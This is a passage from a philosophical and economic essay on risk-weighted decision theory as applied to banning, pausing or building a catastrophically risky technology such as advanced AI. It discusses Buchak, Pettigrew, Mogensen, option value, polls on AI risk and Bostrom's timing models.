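These weights are very high because the cautious half only slightly prefers the ban, while the other half strongly prefers to build. Pettigrew does not say how much extra weight is right, but counting one person 27 times would be hard to defend to the others. At a 50% chance of catastrophe, with misery still twice as likely as extinction, the cautious half needs no extra weight. An even mix of risk-neutral people and people with *k* = 2 would value building at about −69 and choose the ban.

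### Caution or consent

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh question whether other people's attitudes to risk should count at all. On Buchak's theory, a person's attitude to risk is only her own judgment about how to pursue her goals. If so, they see little reason to use her judgment when deciding what is good for her, unless we are acting as her legal proxy or elected representative. This exception matters here because a government that bans a technology represents its citizens. But it covers only present citizens, since future people haven't chosen anyone to represent them.

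They also think it is more natural to say that the climbers' leader should turn back because going on would expose the others to a serious risk of harm that they have not agreed to. This explanation fits other cases better. A surgeon may perform a risky operation that is likely to help a patient who has agreed to it, even without knowing how risk averse the patient is. Pettigrew's principle seems to forbid this, because the patient might be very cautious. It also seems fine to give someone a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash. Pettigrew can allow this only because he limits his principle to harms, which suggests to Kowalczyk and Venkatesh that harm was what mattered all along.

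They claim only that a duty to avoid unconsented harm would explain people's intuitions better, not that there is such a duty. The duty would still count against building a dangerous technology, since billions of people will never agree to the risk. This would be true whatever their values of *k*, so this case for a ban does not rely on risk aversion. But if everyone had to consent, the duty would also forbid nuclear power and probably most new industries. A weaker version would have to specify how large a risk people may impose on one another, which is close to the question we started with.

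### When the choice changes who will exist

The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that many policies affect both who will be born and how well they live. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh argue that this makes it impossible to follow the attitudes of everyone affected. In their case "Earlier or Later?", a woman can have a child in her turbulent twenties or a different child in her stable thirties. The earlier child would have an equal chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, and would grow up risk averse. The later child would certainly have a satisfactory life, and would grow up to love risk.

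They give no numbers, so we will assume that a very happy life is worth 100, a very unhappy one −100 and a satisfactory one 10, and that the cautious child has *k* = 2 and the bold one *k* = 0.5.

| Whose attitude we use | Having a child earlier | Having a child later | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious child (exists only if she chooses earlier) | −50 | 10 | Later |
| Bold child (exists only if she chooses later) | 41 | 10 | Earlier |

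If she has the child earlier, the only child affected is the cautious one, whose attitude favors waiting. If she waits, the only child affected is the bold one, whose attitude favors not waiting. So whichever she does, she should have done the other. It would also be strange to say that she wronged a child with a satisfactory life merely because that child likes risk.

One solution is to judge each option by the attitude to risk of the child who would exist if she chose it. The earlier child's prospects are then worth −50 and the later child's 10, so she should wait. But Kowalczyk and Venkatesh show that this solution fails in another case, "City or Suburb?". Wherever the parents live, their child has an even chance of a very happy or very unhappy life. The suburb is slightly more pleasant, but children grow up cautious there and bold in the city. If living in the suburb adds 1 to either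 life, the suburban child's prospects are worth −49 by her own attitude, and the city child's are worth 41 by his. By this solution, the parents should choose the city, even though the chances are the same there and either life would be slightly worse.

A permanent ban could easily create the same problem. Suppose that, in the running example, people who grow up with the technology would have *k* = 2.5 because they live with its dangers, while people who grow up under the ban would have *k* = 2. Judging by the original odds, the people under the ban would say that we should have built the technology, and the people living with it would say that we should have banned it.

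Pettigrew foresaw some of this difficulty. He suggests that we should at least refuse a risk if we would refuse it for every population that might exist. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that every possible population would be cautious enough, and note that the puzzles return if some are more cautious than others. The Risk Principle is less vulnerable, because we should assign both populations the same cautious attitude as long as we know nothing about the attitudes of either.

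### Adding up each person's prospects

Mogensen accepts that we might owe people respect for their attitudes to risk, but argues that both Buchak and Pettigrew draw the wrong conclusion from this. When choosing for a group, we can apply a risk function in two ways. We can calculate how good the prospect is for each person, using that person's own attitude to risk, and add up the results. Or we can add up everyone's welfare in each outcome and apply a single risk function to the totals. The two methods agree if everyone is risk-neutral, but otherwise they may not.

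Mogensen shows this with an Allais case for two people, Afryea and Beom-seok. They have the same attitude to risk and would get the same welfare from any given sum of money. What they win again depends on which of 100 tickets is drawn.

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble E: Afryea | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| Gamble E: Beom-seok | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
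| Gamble F: Afryea | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Gamble F: Beom-seok | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

As in the earlier Allais example, let $0 be worth 0, $1 million worth 1 and $5 million worth 2, with *k* = 2. Under gamble E, Afryea's prospects are worth 0.9901 and Beom-seok's 0.0121, or 1.0022 together. Under gamble F, they are worth 1 and 0.02, or 1.02 together. Each of them prefers F, so the total is higher under F too.

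But on each ticket, the two gambles give people the same amounts of welfare and differ only in who gets which amount. Total welfare is 1 on tickets 1 to 89, 3 on tickets 90 to 99 and 1 on ticket 100, whichever gamble we choose. Any rule based only on total welfare must therefore rank E and F as equally good.

Mogensen thinks that someone who respects people's attitudes to risk must choose F. Choosing E would override what both of them want for themselves, much as a paternalist does. But a consequentialist, who thinks that only the goodness of outcomes matters, has no reason to prefer F. This is a problem for Pettigrew, whose argument for hastening extinction is directed at consequentialists and applies a risk function to total welfare.

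Kowalczyk and Venkatesh use a very similar case to argue for a different conclusion. They doubt that a policymaker could justify making a third person pay for gamble F over gamble E. They infer that people's preferences about risk do not reflect what is best for them, which removes one reason to follow those preferences.

Pettigrew replies that any sensible way of promoting total welfare will sometimes go against what everyone affected prefers. In his example, Ann is risk neutral, Bob has *k* = 1.4, and what they get depends on a fair coin toss.

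| | Heads | Tails | Value by the person's own attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A: Ann | 12 | −8 | 2 |
| Option A: Bob | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Option B: Ann | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Option B: Bob | 12 | −8 | −0.42 |

Both prefer option A. But total welfare is 13 or −7 under option B and 12 or −8 under option A, so B is better by 1 however the coin lands. Someone who maximizes expected total welfare would also choose B. According to Mogensen, Pettigrew has since added that we must justify to people the risk function we use, not every choice we make with it.

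Mogensen answers that he objects to the motive. It may be right to override what everyone wants for the sake of total welfare, but it is odd to say that we chose our risk function out of respect for them. Telling Afryea and Beom-seok that gamble E is best by their shared risk function is also a poor defense, because E would be exactly as good as F by any risk function. This seems right as an objection to the argument from respect, but it does not affect someone who is risk averse about total welfare for her own reasons.

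For people who are certain to exist, the dispute matters less to the decision about a ban than these cases suggest. The two methods disagree when one person's good luck offsets another's bad luck. If everyone flourishes, dies or suffers together, as in the running example, both methods give the same answer for people who share an attitude to risk.

### Prospects of people who may never exist

The more serious problem is that the choice between building and banning also affects who will ever live. To work out a person's risk-weighted prospects, we have to rank the possible outcomes by how good they are for her. Mogensen argues that outcomes in which she does not exist have no value for her, not even zero. Her prospects are therefore undefined, and so is any sum that includes them. Total welfare still has a value in every outcome, so we could apply a risk function to that instead, but this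 is the method that failed to respect Afryea and Beom-seok.

Some philosophers give nonexistence a value of zero. Mogensen finds this incredible, arguing that someone who does not exist has no level of welfare, just as she has no height or weight. A more promising fix is to consider each possible population separately. We work out each member's prospects assuming that population exists, add them up, and apply a risk function to the totals. Mogensen rejects this too, using an example from Timothy Luke Williamson with three equally likely states of the world and *k* = 2.

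| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afryea | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Beom-seok | Does not exist | 0 | 10 |
| Csaba, under gamble G | 0 | 0 | Does not exist |
| Csaba, under gamble H | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The gambles differ only in state 3, where Csaba has a life worth living under gamble H but doesn't exist under gamble G. Under G, each state has a different population, with totals of 4, 10 and 10, so G is worth 4 + 6 × (2/3)², or 6.67. Under H, the same three people exist in states 2 and 3, so we have to treat those states together. Given that one of them occurs, Afryea's prospects are worth 2.5, Beom-seok's 2.5 and Csaba's 0.25, a total of 5.25. H is then worth 4 + 1.25 × (2/3)², or 4.56. Adding a good life makes the gamble look much worse because the method now applies caution twice, within the population and again between populations.

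Mogensen knows of no method that respects people's attitudes to risk when the population is fixed and still gives acceptable results when it varies. We could count only the people who are certain to exist, and treat effects on everyone else as a separate, more impersonal part of morality. Mogensen finds this reasonable, but it makes respect for attitudes to risk largely irrelevant to the long-run future. In deciding on a ban, we would consider only the attitudes of people alive now. They have a lot to gain or lose, but almost all of the 1,000 units in a long flourishing future would go to people who may never be born.

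### The complaint of people denied a flourishing future

People living under a ban might object that they would gladly have accepted a 30% chance of catastrophe for a 70% chance of a flourishing future, and that nobody asked them. Under the Risk Principle, this complaint doesn't count, because people can blame us for taking too much risk if the outcome is bad, but not for taking too little if it is good.

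Buchak admits to not knowing why this asymmetry exists, since nothing in decision theory suggests one. The defense is that it matches how we choose for others and which complaints we accept as fair, as in the seatbelt example. But the passengers lose very little by being late compared with what they would lose in a crash. In the running example, people can lose almost as much from a ban as from building the technology. If the technology would have cured fatal diseases, as Bostrom expects of superintelligence, people who die of those diseases under a ban lose as much as the victims of a crash do, and it is hard to see why they would have no right to complain.

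Kowalczyk and Venkatesh suggest two ways to treat both kinds of complaint equally. One is to average all the reasonable attitudes. If these are spread evenly from *k* = 1 to *k* = 2.58, building is worth about 210 in the running example, so we should build. The other is to call one option better only if it is better by every reasonable attitude. Neither building nor banning is then better than the other.

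The asymmetry has another possible explanation, which Buchak does not offer. If humanity builds the technology and the result is lasting misery, the people who suffer will exist and can complain. If humanity bans it, most of the people who would have flourished will never exist, and most of the people who live under the ban would not have been born without it. So hardly anyone in later generations can say that the ban made them worse off. This would explain why bad outcomes produce more complaints, but the explanation does not depend on anyone's attitude to risk. The same reasoning would also count against having any descendants, because ordinary survival carries some chance of miserable lives too.

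### What people say they would accept

Pettigrew cites studies from 1979 to 2003 as evidence that most people are risk averse, and expects future people to be so too. There is less evidence about how cautious people want to be on behalf of others. Buchak notes that the limit of five times roughly matches a 1993 study by Nord, in which people made a hypothetical choice about medical outcomes for a group. The match is suggestive, but the study measured how much more people care about the worse-off half of a group than about the better-off half. Someone could care a great deal about the worst off and still be willing to gamble with her own prospects.

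*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) describes a survey of 933 Australians about risks from AI. Half of them would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years. To reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, 80% would support delaying advanced AI by 10 years, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay. Nearly all (94%) expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the chance of dying is about 1 in 30 million per flight. The survey's technical report dates from November 2025 (University of Queensland, *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap*, 2026).

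Risk aversion in Buchak's sense cannot plausibly explain the answers about the 1% risk, even though they look extremely risk averse. Consider someone with 40 years left to live who cares only about how long she lives. If she is risk neutral, she should accept up to a 33% chance of being killed in order to have 60 years instead. At Buchak's limit, she should still accept about 15%. She would refuse a 1% chance only if her *k* were above 40.

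Most people who refused probably had other reasons. They may care about their children and later generations, or think that 20 more years of old age would add little. They may also doubt that the benefits would arrive, since only 23% of respondents trust technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. None of these reasons requires giving bad outcomes extra weight.

Support for the 10-year delay is not evidence of risk aversion either. If the same person expects 20 extra years from AI, going ahead now gives her an average of 0.95 × 60 = 57 more years. Waiting gives her 10 + 0.995 × 50, or about 60, if she lives through the decade and still gets the full benefit. A risk-neutral person would therefore wait. Support for a 50-year delay is more revealing, because many respondents would not live to see the end of it and so seem to be thinking of other people.

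Americans are more divided when safety requires giving something up. Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), an article from the Russian state news agency, reports an online poll that Public First ran for Politico from September 13 to 15, 2026. In that poll, 43% of respondents would accept the United States falling behind other countries in AI if that made the systems safer, and 37% would take the risk to stay ahead. When asked about pausing the development of more advanced systems, 48% agreed and 31% wanted to continue because of the benefits. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll from the same month, found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, which is some evidence against public support for a permanent ban.

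Other polls measure worry, which is a poor guide to how much risk people would accept. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of respondents are concerned about a potential AI threat to human survival. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered US voters in which 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Such a low priority is hard to reconcile with a considered judgment that extinction is likely, so we should be careful about inferring a precise attitude to risk from any of these answers.

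Better surveys could separate attitudes to risk from values and beliefs by asking people to choose between the same outcomes at many different probabilities. Even then, the conclusion would depend on the principle we apply. Buchak would not take a risk for a stranger if a sizable minority of people would refuse it, so half of Australians refusing a 1% risk would be more than enough to rule it out. Pettigrew would need to know how cautious each group is and how much extra weight it should get. And we can infer future people's attitudes from a survey of living people only if attitudes stay much the same, which Pettigrew expects and Buchak thinks we have no good reason to assume.

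Another answer is to leave the decision to a fair political process. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) defines risk tolerance as the total level of risk that society is willing to accept from AI. It recommends that regulators set this level through democratically legitimate processes, as they do in other dangerous industries. At present, AI developers set it implicitly when they decide which precautions to take, and most outsiders cannot follow how they do so.

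The framework also recommends eventually expressing the tolerance as probability multiplied by severity, which is a risk-neutral measure. By that measure, a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 8 billion people is as bad as the certain death of 8 million. A public with *k* = 2 would consider it about as bad as the certain death of 16 million. Regulators who used this measure could let the public decide how much risk to accept overall, but not how to compare one risk with another.

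## Permanent ban or pause: the value of waiting to learn

Besides building a dangerous technology or banning it permanently, humanity could hold off for a while, study the technology and decide later. Both building at once and banning permanently give up the chance to decide with better information.

Economists call the worth of keeping such a choice open its option value, or quasi-option value. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, introduced the idea, as did the economist Claude Henry in the same year. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model with a tract of land that people can develop or preserve in each of two periods. Nobody can undo development. Its later benefits are uncertain, but people will learn what they are before the second period begins. If they develop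 the land now, they are stuck with the result, while if they preserve it they can still choose either way. The option value is

E[max(*D*, *N*)] − max(E[*D*], E[*N*]),

where *D* and *N* are the later benefits of developing and not developing, and E stands for the expected value. The first term is what people can expect if they choose after learning the benefits, and the second is what they can expect if they must choose beforehand. The difference is never negative, because people who learn more can always do what they would have done anyway. It also does not depend on risk aversion. But it can be outweighed: if the immediate benefits are large enough, people should develop the land despite losing the option.

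Preserving the land for now leaves development possible, whereas a truly permanent ban on a technology rules out building it later. Option value therefore counts against the ban as well as against building.

### A pause in the running example

Suppose that a free pause would reveal for certain how building would turn out. There is a 70% chance that it reveals a flourishing future, in which case humanity builds. Otherwise humanity bans the technology and gets a future worth 1. At *k* = 2.5, the risk-weighted expected utility (REU) of the pause is

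1 + 999 × 0.7^2.5 ≈ 410.6.

| *k* | Build at once | Ban forever | Pause, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 1 | 700 |
| 2 | 130 | 1 | 490 |
| 2.5 | −17.6 | 1 | 411 |

Every chooser in the table should pause, and the most cautious one gains the most from doing so. Pausing is worth about 410 more to her than her next best option, compared with 200 more for a risk-neutral chooser.

A pause might collapse, so that someone builds the technology before the results are in. If this happens with probability *q*, the REU of the pause is

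−1,000 + 1,000 × (1 − 0.2*q*)^2.5 + (1 − 0.3*q*)^2.5 + 999 × 0.7^2.5.

This stays above 1 until *q* reaches about 95%. The limit is so high because, for this chooser, building without learning more first is only slightly worse than the ban. If building carried a 50% chance of catastrophe, with misery still twice as likely as extinction, she would prefer the ban once the chance of collapse passed about 22%.

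A pause might also become a permanent ban, as Bostrom fears. This possibility gives supporters of a ban no reason to reject a pause, since at worst they would get the ban they wanted. It matters more to people who would otherwise build the technology. A risk-neutral chooser should build at once if the chance of the pause becoming permanent is above about 29%, and someone with *k* = 2 should do so if it is above about 49%.

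### Imperfect tests and costly delays

Real tests make mistakes. Suppose that the test gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, whether the technology is good or bad, and that humanity builds only after a pass. The chance of a flourishing future is then 63%, the chance of extinction 1% and the chance of misery 2%. In the remaining 34% of cases humanity bans the technology. At *k* = 2.5 this is worth

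−1,000 + 1,000 × 0.98^2.5 + 0.97^2.5 + 999 × 0.63^2.5 ≈ 266.

The errors reduce the pause's value by about a third, but the pause is still far better than the ban. Following the test is worse than the ban when the error rate is above about 32%.

In Bostrom's model, a system's probability of failing a test equals its current chance of causing a catastrophe. Such tests can identify a very dangerous system but cannot reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% one. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. Much of the benefit of testing depends on whether decision-makers are willing to change their plans based on the results.

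People also have to be able to learn without building. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out that companies may have to drill offshore to find out whether there is oil, while scientists can study a wild area's medicinal plants without developing the land. If the only way to learn is to build, the prospect of learning favors building at least a little. Bostrom's proposal to pause late, once researchers have a superintelligent system to study, rests partly on learning by building. For a technology that could kill everyone, this works only if people can build enough to learn from without already taking most of the risk.

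Waiting also has a downside, since people die in the meantime. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, which counts only the years of life of people now alive, safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. If that share is 10%, his formula implies that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19%, which takes four and a half years from a starting risk of 30%. If the share is only 1%, it is best to launch at once at any risk below about 69%, because waiting would lose more years of life than the added safety would save.

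### Does the prospect of learning justify more caution now?

People can make limited use of many technologies while scientists find out how harmful they are. The promise of better science might make people more careful in the meantime, or less careful because they expect to correct their course later. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, showed that either response can be right, depending on the shape of the utility function.

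In their model, people consume a good that may turn out to be toxic, and the damage depends on how much has built up over two periods. They compare two societies with the same beliefs about the danger, one of which expects to learn more before the second period. Better information will let that society choose better, so it can expect to be richer later and has less reason to hold back now. But its later consumption will also vary more, because it will respond to good or bad news, and this gives it a reason to be careful. The reason for care wins only if

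*P* ≥ 2*A*, where *A* = −*v*″/*v*′ and *P* = −*v*‴/*v*″.

Here *v* is the utility of consumption in the second period, and the primes mark its first, second and third derivatives. *A* measures dislike of risk. *P* measures prudence, which is how strongly a person wants to save when the future becomes more uncertain. Prudence must therefore be at least twice as strong as the dislike of risk.

For the utility functions that Jones uses, *A* is *γ*/*c* and *P* is (*γ* + 1)/*c*, so the condition holds only if *γ* is 1 or less. When *γ* is 1, the prospect of learning makes no difference. Someone with *γ* = 2, who would accept very little risk of extinction for more wealth, should consume more of the suspect good now if she expects to learn more later. A sharply curved utility function can therefore support refusing a dangerous technology without supporting extra caution while the science improves.

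The condition is sufficient for this family of functions, and also when the risk is small or the harm has only two possible levels. Gollier and colleagues prove that no general rule exists for utility functions outside a somewhat wider family.

The result changes if people cannot reverse the buildup, because they then have a further reason to hold back. In a simulation with *γ* = 0.5, faster learning cuts consumption in the first period from 10 to 4 if people can reverse the buildup, and to less than 2 if they can't. With *γ* = 2 the two effects conflict, and faster learning can either raise or lower consumption. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that irreversibility favors keeping options open in more cases than economists had recognized, but not when people are very reluctant to shift consumption between periods.

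### When a cautious chooser refuses free information

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that people who maximize expected utility never expect to lose by looking at free evidence before they choose. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, explain that this result fails for any theory that allows the Allais choices, if people decide afresh at each step.

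The chooser with *k* = 2, who prefers gamble B, the certain million, to gamble A, would rather not be told whether her ticket is one of the last eleven. If it is not, A and B pay the same. If it is, A is worth 2 × (10/11)², or about 1.65, and B is worth 1, so she will switch to A. Accepting the information therefore amounts to choosing A, which is worth 0.9901 to her now, while B is worth 1.

The same thing can happen with a pause. Suppose the test of the technology is wrong 40% of the time. The table shows how the chooser with *k* = 2.5 sees her situation.

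| When she evaluates building after a pass | Chance of flourishing | Weight on flourishing | Chance of misery | Weight on misery | REU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.19 | −73 |
| After the test gives a pass | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 203 |

If the technology passed the test, she would build it, because she would then value building at 203 and banning at 1. But before the test, she values the plan of following its result at −73, so she refuses the free test and bans the technology. A risk-neutral chooser would build regardless of this poor test's result, so she would neither gain nor lose by taking it.

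Buchak's defense is that evidence can mislead. A mistaken pass would lead to a catastrophe that the ban would have avoided, and there is a 12% chance of that here. For someone who maximizes expected utility, the chance that evidence will improve her choice always makes up for this danger, but a cautious person may give the danger more weight. This is a reasonable defense of refusing a bad test, but it gives no reason to refuse a perfect one. REU would never recommend refusing a perfect test, because choosing with full knowledge is at least as good in every case as choosing without it.

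Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that a risk-averse person can have reason to avoid evidence even if all she wants is accurate beliefs. Expected utility theory has a milder version of this problem. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth shows that people who follow the theory may have to refuse free information if they are unsure how they will revise their beliefs. A government that expects to misread a safety test could be in that position.

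A chooser who sticks to her plans can avoid the loss. In *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, Ye argues that having more evidence is never worse for someone who is sure to follow the plan that looked best in advance, because it only adds to the plans she can choose from. The chooser in the table could take the test and then ban the technology whatever the result, which would make the test harmless but useless.

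### When a new ability makes waiting worse

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh describe a case in which REU counts against waiting for a useful ability. Two planets have civilizations, ours and another. There is a 70% chance that both will become utopias, worth 100 each, and a 30% chance that both will become dystopias, worth −100 each. An extinct planet is worth 0. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², leaving one planet alone is worth −100 + 200 × 0.7² = −2, so someone who judges by REU would prefer extinction on either planet.

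Humanity can die out now and do nothing about the other planet. Or it can wait for a technology that might let it reach the other planet and prevent civilization there, and then die out. The technology has a 50% chance of proving feasible.

| | Other planet a dystopia | Other planet extinct | Other planet a utopia | REU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die out now | 30% | 0 | 70% | −2 |
| Wait | 15% | 50% | 35% | −15.5 |

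Waiting is worth −100 + 100 × 0.85² + 100 × 0.35² = −15.5. So the chooser would rather act now, even though waiting might let her prevent a gamble she considers unacceptable.

This happens because an outcome's weight in REU depends on its rank as well as its probability. Waiting halves the chances of dystopia and utopia and puts an outcome worth 0 between them. The weight on dystopia falls by a little less than half, from 0.51 to 0.28, but the weight on utopia falls by three quarters, from 0.49 to 0.12. The same effect made an unreliable ban worth less than open building at *k* = 2.5.

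Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that Buchak's defense does not help here, because waiting for an ability carries no risk of misleading anyone. They leave open whether the case is a strong reason to abandon REU. The case depends on a near tie. With these values, the chooser both prefers extinction and refuses to wait only if the chance of utopia is between about 61% and 71%. Below that range she would wait, and above it she would want both civilizations to continue. Still, a theory meant to describe sensible caution should not count a useful ability as a threat, even in a narrow range of cases.

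### Can anything short of a permanent ban hold?

Defenders of a permanent ban can reply that a temporary one would not work. If companies expect a pause to end, they have reason to keep preparing for its end. Bostrom warns that chips and algorithms could keep improving during a pause in AI development, so that AI would advance more suddenly and dangerously once the pause ended. Officials or developers who stand to gain from building the technology might also declare it safe too soon. Gollier and colleagues suggest that the precautionary principle may serve partly as a safeguard against opportunistic decision-makers whom society cannot fully monitor. The chooser who doesn't trust herself to respond well to a poor test also has a reason to commit herself in advance.

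Bostrom worries more that a pause will never end. Each time the launch date arrives, people may postpone it again. Competition would probably prevent this, but a single international body in charge of the timing could delay forever. Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares, who propose a treaty of unlimited duration to ban superintelligence, seem to favor building it eventually, after a presumably very long delay.

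The worry about permanence is weaker if later generations can repeal a ban, but companies then have the same reason to prepare as they would during a pause, and the ban loses the credibility that was supposed to justify making it permanent. Repeal also helps only if people repeal the ban for good reasons. At *k* = 2.5, a ban with a 50% chance of repeal is worth about 73 if people then build the technology only after a perfect test, but it is worse than building at once if they build without testing.

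A law could instead prohibit the technology until it meets a fixed safety standard. Bostrom thinks this might be better in theory than an outright ban, but he also thinks governments would struggle to write sensible criteria precisely enough. In the running example, the criteria would not have to be very precise. Even the chooser with *k* = 2.5 would prefer the conditional ban to a permanent one if the criteria were wrong less than about 32% of the time.
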